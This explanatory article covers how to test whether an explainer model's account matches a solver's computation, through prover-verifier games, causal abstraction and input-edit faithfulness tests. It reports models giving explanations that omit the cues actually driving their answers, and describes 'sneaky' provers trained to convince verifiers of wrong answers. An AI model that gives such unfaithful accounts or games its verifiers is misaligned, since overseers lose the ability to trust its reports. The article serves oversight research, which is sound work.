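# Testing whether an explainer model's account matches a solver's internal computation

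## Solvers, explainers and the gap between them

In research on AI oversight, a solver is a model that answers questions, and an explainer is a second model, or a separate role of the same model, that writes an account of how the solver reached each answer. Developers train the solver only for accuracy and rely on the explainer to give reasons. This arrangement is part of a wider effort to let people, or weaker AI systems, check work they could not have done themselves. A true account can help a reviewer catch an answer that looks right but rests on a bad reason, such as a lucky guess or a hint left in the question. The reviewer can't check the solver's reasoning from an account that is convincing but false.

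A solver's trace and its activations are both evidence of how it reached its answer. The trace is the reasoning that many solvers write out before they answer (most papers call it the chain of thought). The model computes with long vectors of numbers, and an activation is the vector at a given layer and word position. The activations produce both the trace and the answer, one piece of text at a time, but the trace need not include all the information in the activations.

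### The legibility tax

It would be simpler to train one model to be both right and clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made the best-known attempt in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models of the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. They called a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. As a baseline, they trained a model by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the right final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, the model worked each question in several ways, and late in training the text became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less reliable at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports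 that they made nearly twice as many errors.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained for both properties together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. Each new verifier then learned from the tricks used in earlier rounds. The helpful solutions stayed readable, but the helpful prover kept only about half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training, a shortfall called the legibility tax. The word "tax" comes from Leike (2022), *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which used "performance tax" for any performance a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.

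The reward itself explains part of the loss of accuracy. In the version that worked best, any solution whose verifier score fell below its batch's average earned −1, whether or not it was correct. Training therefore penalized methods that the small verifier could not follow, even when they gave the right answer. The model also uses the trace to work out its answer, so constraining how the trace reads constrains how the model solves the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this, and wrote that their estimate of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". They also noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. If so, some of the loss comes from their particular game rather than from legibility itself.

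It is unclear how generally making a model's reasoning more legible lowers its accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mild case in which a reward for keeping the trace in one language left a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores about the same and lowered its coding score slightly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, truncated the traces of 12 open models and had much weaker models finish them. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on usefulness. The evidence on outright gibberish is even weaker. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters in the traces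 of DeepSeek's R1 and two other models. A later re-run, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changed only the company hosting R1, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30.

A single model can be trained to be both correct and clear, at least when the model is small and the tasks are reasoning puzzles. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for the answer alone. On 17 of the tasks, the trace became less sufficient, meaning that a separate model given only the trace less often reached the answer it gave when it had both the trace and the question. Adding a reward for sufficiency raised that measure again at about the same accuracy.

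The case for a separate explainer does not depend on the tax being universal, though. Kirchner and colleagues themselves proposed letting one model reason in whatever form gives the best answers, then training a second model to turn the working into a proof that people can follow. Training the second model does not change the solver's weights, so it cannot lower the solver's accuracy. They also proposed this for safety, because training pressure on a trace might teach a model to hide its intent, and developers with a separate explainer do not need to apply that pressure.

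### The decoupled prover-verifier game

Kim and Lee (2026) built this second model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* and called it a translator. In the terms above, it is an explainer and its output is an account.

Kim and Lee first trained the solver, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-chat, by reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K-Aug dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then kept the solver fixed and sampled 16 solutions from it for each of 16,000 problems, half of them to train the translators and half to train the verifier.

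The translator also starts as Llama-2-7b-chat and plays two roles. The faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and must rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The sneaky translator also receives the true answer, and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem first to be sure of getting it wrong. The verifier, a smaller model (Qwen2-1.5B), reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Its training data combine both translators' output from every round so far, with the most weight on recent rounds. Kim and Lee alternated between training translators and training verifiers for eight rounds, restarting each time from the original base models.

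The translator's reward works as follows. For each problem and role the translator writes four texts, and Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores for those four to have mean zero and unit variance. Call the rescaled score *v′*. A text then earns:

- −2 if its final answer breaks the role. For the faithful translator that means an answer different from the solver's, and for the sneaky translator it means the true answer.
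- −2 if the answer fits the role but *v′* is zero or below.
- *v′* if the answer fits the role, *v′* is positive, and the text comes either from the sneaky translator or from the faithful translator on a problem that the solver got right.
- −*v′* if the answer fits the role and *v′* is positive, but the text comes from the faithful translator on a problem that the solver got wrong.

The last case discourages the faithful translator from making a solver's mistake look good.

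Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators then respond as well as they can. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.) Theorem 1 establishes that the players are at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- the faithful translator's final answer always equals the solver's;
- the verifier gives a score of 1 to every text of the faithful translator that ends in a correct answer (completeness);
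- the verifier gives a score of 0 to every possible text that ends in a wrong answer (soundness).

The main direction of the proof is by contradiction. A perfect classifier would have zero loss, so a verifier at equilibrium must too, and completeness follows. If some text with a wrong answer scored above zero, the sneaky translator could gain by writing it. If the faithful translator's answer ever differed from the solver's, the translator could gain by switching to the solver's answer, because any text that fits its role earns more than any text that does not.

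The theorem does not determine the content of the account. Suppose the verifier works out every right answer itself and ignores the reasoning, while the translator prints only the solver's final answer. All three conditions hold, so this is also an equilibrium. In practice, the verifier's limits presumably push the translator towards real steps, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model cannot solve every problem alone and has to rely on the text.

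On 1,024 test problems, the untrained base model scored 9.6%, the trained solver 57.0%, and the faithful translator, working from the solver's solutions, 56.9%. The translator's final answer agreed with the solver's in all but about two cases (99.8%). A coupled game like that of Kirchner and colleagues, in which a single prover had to be both correct and checkable, reached 22.3%.

The first comparison is reliable, since the translator lost about one problem in a thousand. The gap of almost 35 points to the coupled game is a poor measure of the tax. Kim and Lee changed several parts of the original method, including the models and the verifier's training loss, and they stopped the coupled game at round 4 because its sneaky prover no longer caught up with the helpful one. They also point out that their coupled prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause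 of its low score. They give a gap of about 20 points for the original experiment, 60% against 80%.

Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. They report that the faithful translator's texts generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

### What "faithful" means in the game

The "faithful" translator is faithful only in that its text ends in the same answer as the solver's. This condition could more plainly be called answer match. The reward depends on the final answer, the verifier's score and whether the solver was right, and no term compares the translator's steps with the solver's. A translator that ignored the solver's working and wrote a new proof of the same answer would get no less reward, and it would get more if the verifier scored the new proof higher.

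Answer match is an easy test here because the prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 99.8% match rate therefore mostly measures whether the translator can copy a number. The translator is also instructed to give the "exact same reasoning" as the solver's, but nothing in training or testing checks whether it does.

One of Kim and Lee's samples illustrates the gap. A librarian lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. The base model answered 126, which leaves out the first day. The trained solver writes that 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 + 126 = 168, and answers 168. The faithful translator of round 8 gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer 168 without showing the addition. That addition is the step that separates the trained solver's solution from the base model's wrong one. The sneaky translator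 of round 8 writes almost the same two steps and ends with 126. Scoring by answer match counts the faithful translator's account as a full success because it ends with 168, even though it omits the addition.

### Fidelity, plausibility and legibility

The stronger property, and the one that oversight needs, is fidelity: how far an account matches what produced the solver's answer. Most papers call it faithfulness, which makes Kim and Lee's narrower use of "faithful" easy to misread. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set it against plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to the people who read it. (They mention an older, technical use of "fidelity" for how well a simple stand-in model copies another model's decisions. That is closer to answer match.)

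An account can be plausible or faithful without being both. One of their examples, a separate component that learns to write explanations from sample explanations, is close to an explainer. Such training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, so it favors plausibility and, in their words, "there is no faithfulness guarantee". They also consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because it carries legal weight without reflecting how the model reached its prediction.

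Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply to testing an explainer. First, people cannot judge an account's fidelity by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the account. A panel that rates accounts is therefore measuring plausibility, however expert its members are. Second, accounts can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have no connection to how the model decided. The verifier in Kim and Lee's game cannot establish fidelity either. Its score measures how convincing a text is to a small model that has learned to predict right answers, so a text can score high regardless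 of what the solver did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an account is, for a particular model and particular kinds of input, rather than treating fidelity as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong.

Legibility is different again. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify whether it is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how well an unaided person can follow a trace, and expressly excludes the quality of the reasoning and its consistency with the final answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on the legibility of their models' traces,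 though they define the word differently. An explanation can be highly legible under any of these definitions and have no fidelity at all. For the librarian's books, an explainer could write that the two days together make four times 42, which is 168. That is correct, short and easy to check, but the solver's trace contains no multiplication by four.

### Four levels of access

How faithful an account could possibly be depends on what the explainer has to work from.

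At the lowest level, the explainer receives only the question and the solver's answer. It can describe how such an answer usually comes about, and sometimes that description will be true of the solver. But if two solvers reached the same answer in different ways, the explainer would have identical inputs for both and could not tell them apart.

An explainer that is given the trace has a record of the particular case. Kim and Lee's translator works at this level, as does a commercial product. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for developers who use the Claude models, the reasoning text that customers see is a summary written by a different model from the one that does the thinking. No setting returns the raw trace, so customers cannot compare the summary with its source. Even with access to the trace, an explainer may not use all of it. A translator, for example,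 can read the whole solution and rely only on the last line. The trace may also be a poor record of how the solver reached its answer. After Yu and colleagues trained their model on answers alone, cutting the trace short barely changed the probability of the final answer on 18 of the 40 tasks. On those tasks, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning, so even a perfect summary of the trace would miss what produced the answer.

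An explainer can also take the solver's activations as input. These may contain information that the trace leaves out, and they can be used even when the solver writes no trace. Explanations of activations are harder to check than summaries of a trace. A reviewer can compare a summary with the trace by reading both, but nobody can read a vector of several thousand numbers and tell whether a sentence describes it correctly, so every check requires some further measurement of the solver.

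An explainer is most closely related to the solver when they share weights, meaning that the explainer is the solver itself in another role or a copy with some extra training. A copy that reads the same question can in principle repeat much of the solver's computation, which an unrelated model cannot do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models with such training describe themselves better than other models describe them, an advantage known as privileged access. Kim and Lee's translator is slightly less closely related to its solver. It starts from the same chat model but lacks the training that raised the solver's score from 9.6% to 57.0%, so whatever the solver learned in that training reaches the translator only through the trace.

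## Stating what the account claims and what would refute it

Before testing a prose explanation, a tester has to turn it into claims that could prove false. This is easy when the explanation has a fixed form. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies models that list the input words that mattered, blank those words out, or rewrite the input so that their own answer should flip. In the last two cases, the tester feeds the new text back to the model and checks whether the answer changes.

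Free-text explanations have no built-in check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a tester can delete a highlighted word from the input but can't do the same with a sentence of explanation. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so it is unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness or only consistency among the model's outputs.

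One remedy is to split the account into single claims and check each one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this for a language model's explanations of dementia forecasts. The idea comes from fact-checking, which compares each claim in a long text with a source. Claims about a solver have no such source, so the tester has to run an experiment.

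Each claim therefore needs an intervention, a predicted effect, and a limit on the prediction's error. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Let Δ be the observed change in the model's raw score for an answer after an intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change that the explanation implies, calculated before the experiment. The explanation agrees with the model if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the tolerance. They also require that training has prepared the model for the altered state, because otherwise the result may only reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input.

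Prose accounts rarely imply a number for Δ̂, so the tester usually has to predict a direction instead, such as "B should become less likely", and set a threshold below which a change counts as none. The tester should write both down before the first run, because a tester who can choose the intervention afterwards will probably find one whose result fits the account.

### An invented exam question

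Consider the following case, in which every figure is invented. A solver receives a multiple-choice chemistry question: which of four equally concentrated solutions in water freezes at the lowest temperature? The options are (A) glucose, (B) calcium chloride, (C) sodium chloride and (D) urea. The prompt also contains a note that a professor favours B. The solver writes a short trace and answers B, as it does in 90 of 100 runs. An explainer that has read the trace then gives this account:

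1. The concentrations are equal, so what matters is how many particles each substance releases when it dissolves.
2. Calcium chloride releases three ions and sodium chloride two, while glucose and urea stay whole.
3. More particles mean a lower freezing point, so the answer is B.

The account never mentions the professor's note.

The chemistry is right, and a reviewer could confirm it from a textbook, which would establish that B is a good answer. The claim to test is that the solver's answer depended on calcium chloride releasing three ions, and checking the chemistry can't establish that.

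### Five kinds of claim

Nearly everything an account can say about a solver falls under one of five headings, and each has its own way of failing.

| Kind of claim | Example from the exam case | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the input mattered | The solver chose B because B was calcium chloride | The tester moves calcium chloride to C, leaves the note alone, and the solver still picks B |
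| The answer depended on a step | Counting ions led to the answer | The tester changes the ion counts in the trace, and the answer stays the same |
| An internal state represents something | At some layer, the solver holds the number of ions for option B | The tester replaces that state with one from a different question, and the answer does not change as the account predicts |
| The solver would act a certain way in other cases | It would pick magnesium chloride (three ions) over potassium chloride (two) | It picks potassium chloride |
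| Nothing else of importance played a part | The note had no influence, since the account leaves it out | The tester removes the note, and the solver picks B much less often |

The first and last rows require input interventions, the second requires a trace intervention, and the third requires access to the solver's activations. The fourth concerns simulatability, which is tested by having a predictor read the account and forecast the solver's answers.

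One sentence can contain several of these claims. "It chose B because calcium chloride releases the most ions" is about the input, a step, and, by implication, what the solver would do if the options were reordered. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the tester edits the ion counts in the trace and the answer stays the same, the written step did not matter, but the solver may still have counted ions in its activations before it wrote anything. A trace intervention therefore only partly refutes an account that includes a step without specifying where it occurred.

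Omissions are hard to test because the tester has to supply the missing factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a workable definition of faithfulness for this case. The tester inserts one factor into the prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful, in this narrow sense, if it mentions the factor exactly when the decision changes. But every account leaves out many things, and passing this test for the professor's note is no evidence about other factors, such as the order of the options. An omission also implies that a factor didn't matter only if the explainer was supposed to report everything that did, so its instructions should ask for that.

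The exam case has a close counterpart in real models. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. Three small open models picked that option about 22% of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen the option, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The exam case also needs a baseline, because the 90 runs out of 100 are no evidence about the note until someone counts how often the solver picks B without it.

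Claims about internal states are the hardest to state in a form that evidence could refute. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish descriptions that identify a state from descriptions of what the state does. Their example explanation has two parts: a state becomes active when apologetic words such as "sorry" appear, and its role is to make the model break bad news gently. A tester can check the first part by looking at when the state is active. The second part is about the state's effects, so a tester can refute it only by changing the state.

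Šekrst and Geld's example of a good test is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This change in the answer would have been very unlikely if the feature had not stood for Texas or the answer had not depended on it.

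### What it means to match the internal computation

The Dallas experiment tests one state, and the theory of causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole account. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a procedure for neural networks. The tester first writes the account as a small causal model, which is a list of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The account matches the solver if each variable corresponds to a place in the network and swapping that place's activation between two runs changes the output as the account predicts.

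For one variable, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a place in the solver that might hold the variable, such as some of the activations at one layer and word position.
2. Run the solver on a *source* input and record the activation at that place.
3. Run the solver on a *base* input, overwrite the activation at that place with the recorded one, and let the solver finish.
4. Work out what the account predicts for the base input if the variable had its value from the source input, and compare this with the solver's output.

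Steps 2 and 3 make up an interchange intervention, which interpretability researchers often call activation patching. Write *S*(*b*, *s*) for the solver's answer on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) for the answer that the account predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of swaps on which the two agree:

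IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*A*(*b*, *s*) = *S*(*b*, *s*)]

The sum runs over the *n* ordered pairs of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If the accuracy is 1 over all possible pairs, the match is exact for that variable and that place. There are usually too many pairs to try them all, so testers estimate the accuracy from a random sample.

### Adding three numbers

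Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain their method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a solver always returns *x* + *y* + *z*. According to one account, it first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*; according to another, it first computes *y* + *z* and then adds *x*. Both accounts predict the correct sum for every input, so no test that only changes the input can distinguish them.

Swapping the intermediate value from a source run into a base run can distinguish the two accounts. For example, the base input could be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). Under the first account, the transplanted value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the solver adds the base's *z* to get 9 + 3 = 12. Under the second, the value is 5 + 7 = 12, and the solver adds the base's *x* to get 12 + 1 = 13.

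The two accounts predict different answers only if *x* and *z* change by different amounts between base and source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) as the source, which illustrates how a swap works but gives 12 under both accounts. An answer of 6, the base's own sum, would suggest that the answer does not depend on the swapped place, and 16, the source's sum, would suggest that the place already holds the whole total. Even 13 is not conclusive, because a solver that begins with *x* + *z* would also return it. Testing a few more pairs of base and source inputs would show which sum the solver computes first.

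A network can also answer every input correctly without matching its account. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes logical AND, so it should answer "true" only if both inputs are true. According to the account, one hidden unit carries the first input and a second unit carries the other. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs for each unit) give an answer that differs from the account's prediction, so the IIA is 81.25%.

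This happens because each unit also responds slightly to the other input. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1. On the input (true, false) the first unit holds 0.45, and on (false, true) the second unit holds 0.50. If the tester copies the 0.45 into the first unit during a run on (false, true), the account predicts "true", because each unit's value now comes from a run in which its own input was true. But the units add up to only 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

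Observing a solver on ordinary data is a weaker test than changing its inputs. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples of coloured digits in which the ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers gave labels that didn't match the digits' shapes on 26% of edits. More data of the same kind would not have revealed this problem, because it never includes the combinations of shape and colour that expose it.

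### How to read the score

Language models rarely give results as clean as the adding example. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. At each layer they searched for the part of the activations that best fitted each account. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had added them all. Between those layers, the account that starts with *x* + *y* fitted better than the other two, probably because the model reads from left to right and has not reached *z* when it processes *y*. But this account was only partly accurate, because the model seems to hold different intermediate values for different inputs and to add *x* and *y* first for only some sums.

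One account, that the model returns the sum of the three numbers with no intermediate step, scored 100% at every layer. It can't fail, because it makes no claim about how the model computes the sum. An explainer can pass the same way by giving a vague account, such as "The solver weighed the options and chose the best one," which no swap could refute. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report accuracy together with what they call strength, the share of inputs for which the account proposes some intermediate step. For a prose account, a tester could similarly report how many of its sentences yielded a claim that could have failed.

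An account with a middling score may also be almost entirely right about one class of inputs and wrong about another, so the tester should report which inputs it is right about. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". The formula "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)" always gives the same result, so the training data don't determine which of the two the model computes. At one place in the middle of the network, the hypothesis that the activation held the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them came out as predicted. The hypothesis held mostly where "*p* and *q*" was false. For those inputs the answer is *r*, so a place that holds only *r* looks as if it holds the answer.

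The score also depends on which mappings the tester may use to locate a variable in the network. Most researchers no longer expect a variable to occupy its own group of neurons, so they look for directions in the space of activations by rotating the activation before the swap and rotating it back afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction to such simple mappings, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. In the paper's experiments, flexible mappings reached an IIA of 100% even on language models with random weights. A reported match means little unless the tester states which mappings were allowed and whether they produce a match on an untrained network.

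Prose accounts rarely name a layer or position, so the tester has to choose where to make the swap. If the swap fails, the account may be wrong, or the tester may have chosen the wrong place. Eftekharizadeh's rule is to report the claim as "not established" rather than false, because the solver might hold the same information elsewhere or in another form.

The account only has to predict the solver's output after the swap, so it does not have to be a complete algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that the accuracy formula uses nothing else from the account. For example, an explainer could just state what the solver would answer if it had counted two ions for calcium chloride instead of three. But two accounts that make the same predictions for every swap get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

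### When matching behaviour is enough

One could object that nobody needs to know which two numbers the solver adds first in the adding example. If two accounts agree on every answer the solver will ever give, a reviewer who believes the wrong one loses nothing. Many questions in oversight also don't depend on the solver's internal steps. The reviewer of the exam answer mainly wants to know whether the professor's note influenced it, and can find out by removing the note, without access to the solver's activations.

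Khanzadeh and colleagues make this reply precise. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate accounts, runs an intervention for which the accounts don't all predict the same result, and discards those that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no permitted intervention would distinguish the remaining accounts. These may still describe different mechanisms, but if the true account was in the original set, they all predict the system correctly for every permitted intervention. For the digit classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

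An account that passes the test is guaranteed to hold only under the interventions the test permitted. Suppose the adding solver fails whenever its intermediate value is above 15. If it adds *x* + *y* first, it will fail on (9, 8, 1), where that value is 17. If it adds *y* + *z* first, the value is only 9 and the solver will get the sum right. A reviewer who had tried only small numbers couldn't tell which account is true, but would need to know in order to predict whether the solver fails on this input.

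Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that people who want an explanation have nearly always seen a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training. An account of the internal computation helps with that only if it describes variables that the system also uses on the new inputs. A match found on a narrow set of inputs, or through a contorted mapping, gives no assurance that the system will use those variables on new inputs.

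How much evidence an account needs therefore depends on how far its reader means to extrapolate from it. For a single exam answer, testing the solver's behavior can be enough. A developer who wants to rely on the account for untried inputs has a much stronger reason to test its claims about the solver's internal computation as well.

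## Changing the solver's input

In the exam case, the tester can begin by deleting the professor's note and running the solver again. The full procedure for an input intervention of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a feature of the input that might have influenced the solver, whether or not the account mentions it.
2. Write a second version of the input that differs only in that feature.
3. Run the solver many times on both versions, starting a fresh session for each run.
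4. Estimate the effect, for example as the difference in how often the solver gives a particular answer.
5. Compare the effect with the account, which should give the feature as a reason if it had a large effect and should not if it had none.

The repeated runs are necessary because most solvers choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer may be a coincidence.

Suppose the tester runs the exam question 20 times with the note and 20 times without it (these figures are invented too). The solver answers B in 18 runs with the note and in 6 runs without it, so the estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The usual approximation for the 95% interval is

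0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.60 ± 0.24,

or roughly 0.36 to 0.84. A hundred runs per version at the same rates would narrow this to between 0.49 and 0.71, but 20 are enough here, because even the lower end is a large effect. The account explains the answer entirely by counting ions, so it leaves out something that mattered a great deal.

The account could still be right about a particular run. The solver picks B in 6 of 20 runs without any note, so the note presumably made the difference in about 12 of the 18 runs that ended in B. The tester can't tell which 12, and should therefore collect an account for every run to judge the explainer. If none of the 18 accounts mentions the note, most of them omit the reason for the answer.

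Deleting the note also shortens the prompt and removes any mention of a professor, either of which could also explain a change in the solver's answers. To rule out those explanations, the tester can add a matched control, a comparison run that keeps everything the same except the factor being tested. Here, the control would use a note of the same length in which the professor has no preference. If the solver then picks B about 6 times in 20, the stated preference caused the change.

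### Choosing the edit

A tester can add a cue, remove one, insert a single word, or change a whole concept. Adding a cue gives the most control, since the tester knows it was absent before and can choose one that has no bearing on the right answer. But the result only covers planted cues, which the explainer may treat differently from ordinary parts of a question. Removing something tests what the original question contained, though it can leave a gap that the solver fills with a guess. A program can easily insert random words thousands of times, but most of them don't change the answer. Changing a concept, such as a job applicant's age, comes closest to testing what accounts usually describe, but usually requires another language model to rewrite the question.

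Changing a concept in the solver's input can reveal an influence that removing it does not. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a question about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, where the low-income man asks for help with measurements. Asked which man was "generally incompetent", GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always chose "undetermined". When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help, so the mention of wealth had been part of why they declined to choose. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, showing a social bias that the removal alone would not have revealed. The GPT models' explanations never gave wealth as a reason.

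The tester also has to decide which features to try. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, without seeing the solver's responses, and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, the program writes one version of an input that promotes it and one that diminishes it, and counts the pairs on which the solver's decision differs. If the feature has no effect, each version should get the favorable decision in about half of those pairs. When many features are tested, some will look influential by chance, so the researchers divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number tested.

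The tester must not reveal to the explainer which edit is under test. If the explainer had been told that the test concerned the professor's note, it could mention the note every time, even with no information about whether the note mattered. The tester should present the edited question as an ordinary case, without the other version, and include edits that turn out to have no effect in the same batch. Asking "Did the note influence the answer?" would also reveal the test.

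### Scoring a set of edits

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the simplest scoring rule, the insertion test. Let *x*′ be the input *x* with some words *W* inserted, *f* the solver's answer, and *e*′ the explanation given for *x*′. Then

*e*′ is unfaithful if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *e*′ contains none of the words in *W*.

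In one example, the model judges how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a musician in a black suit. It answers "neutral". Changing "suit" to "blue suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation is that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the color.

Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to small models trained to answer and explain, on three language tasks. For the worst model on each task, they found at least one such failure on 37%, 52% and 59% of the test inputs. The program tried many insertions per input and needed only one failure, so a longer search would have found more, and these percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general.

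The insertion test has a serious flaw, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out: an explanation that repeats the whole input can never fail it. They proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which also uses the edits that had little effect. For each edit *i*, let *P* and *Q* be the solver's probabilities for the possible answers before and after. The impact of the edit is the total variation distance between them,

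*I*ᵢ = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|, summed over the answers *y*,

and *M*ᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two:

CCT = Σ(*I*ᵢ − *Ī*)(*M*ᵢ − *M̄*) / √(Σ(*I*ᵢ − *Ī*)² × Σ(*M*ᵢ − *M̄*)²)

A score of 0 means that mentions carry no information about impact. Impact depends on how far an edit moves an answer's probability, so an edit that raises it from 1% to 49% counts for much more than one that raises it from 49% to 51%, although only the second changes which of two answers is more likely.

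Explanations can score well under one rule and poorly under the other. On a quiz of common-sense questions, the explanations of Llama-2-70B (a Meta model from 2023) omitted 24% of the words that had changed its answer, its best result on the insertion test. But the CCT was 0.08, because the explanations restated so much of each question that they mentioned unimportant words nearly as often as influential ones. On a task about pairs of sentences, the explanations omitted more of the influential words (29%), but the CCT was higher, at 0.41.

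Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, proved the point about repetition. A model whose mentions are statistically unrelated to impact can get a perfect score on the insertion test, but its correlation can't be better than 0. They also found a problem with the correlation itself. Suppose each edit either changes the answer or doesn't, and let *h* be the share of influential edits that the explanations mention, *a* the share of the other edits that they mention, and *k* the ratio of influential edits to others. The correlation is then

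√*k* (*h* − *a*) / √((*kh* + *a*)(*k*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *a*)).

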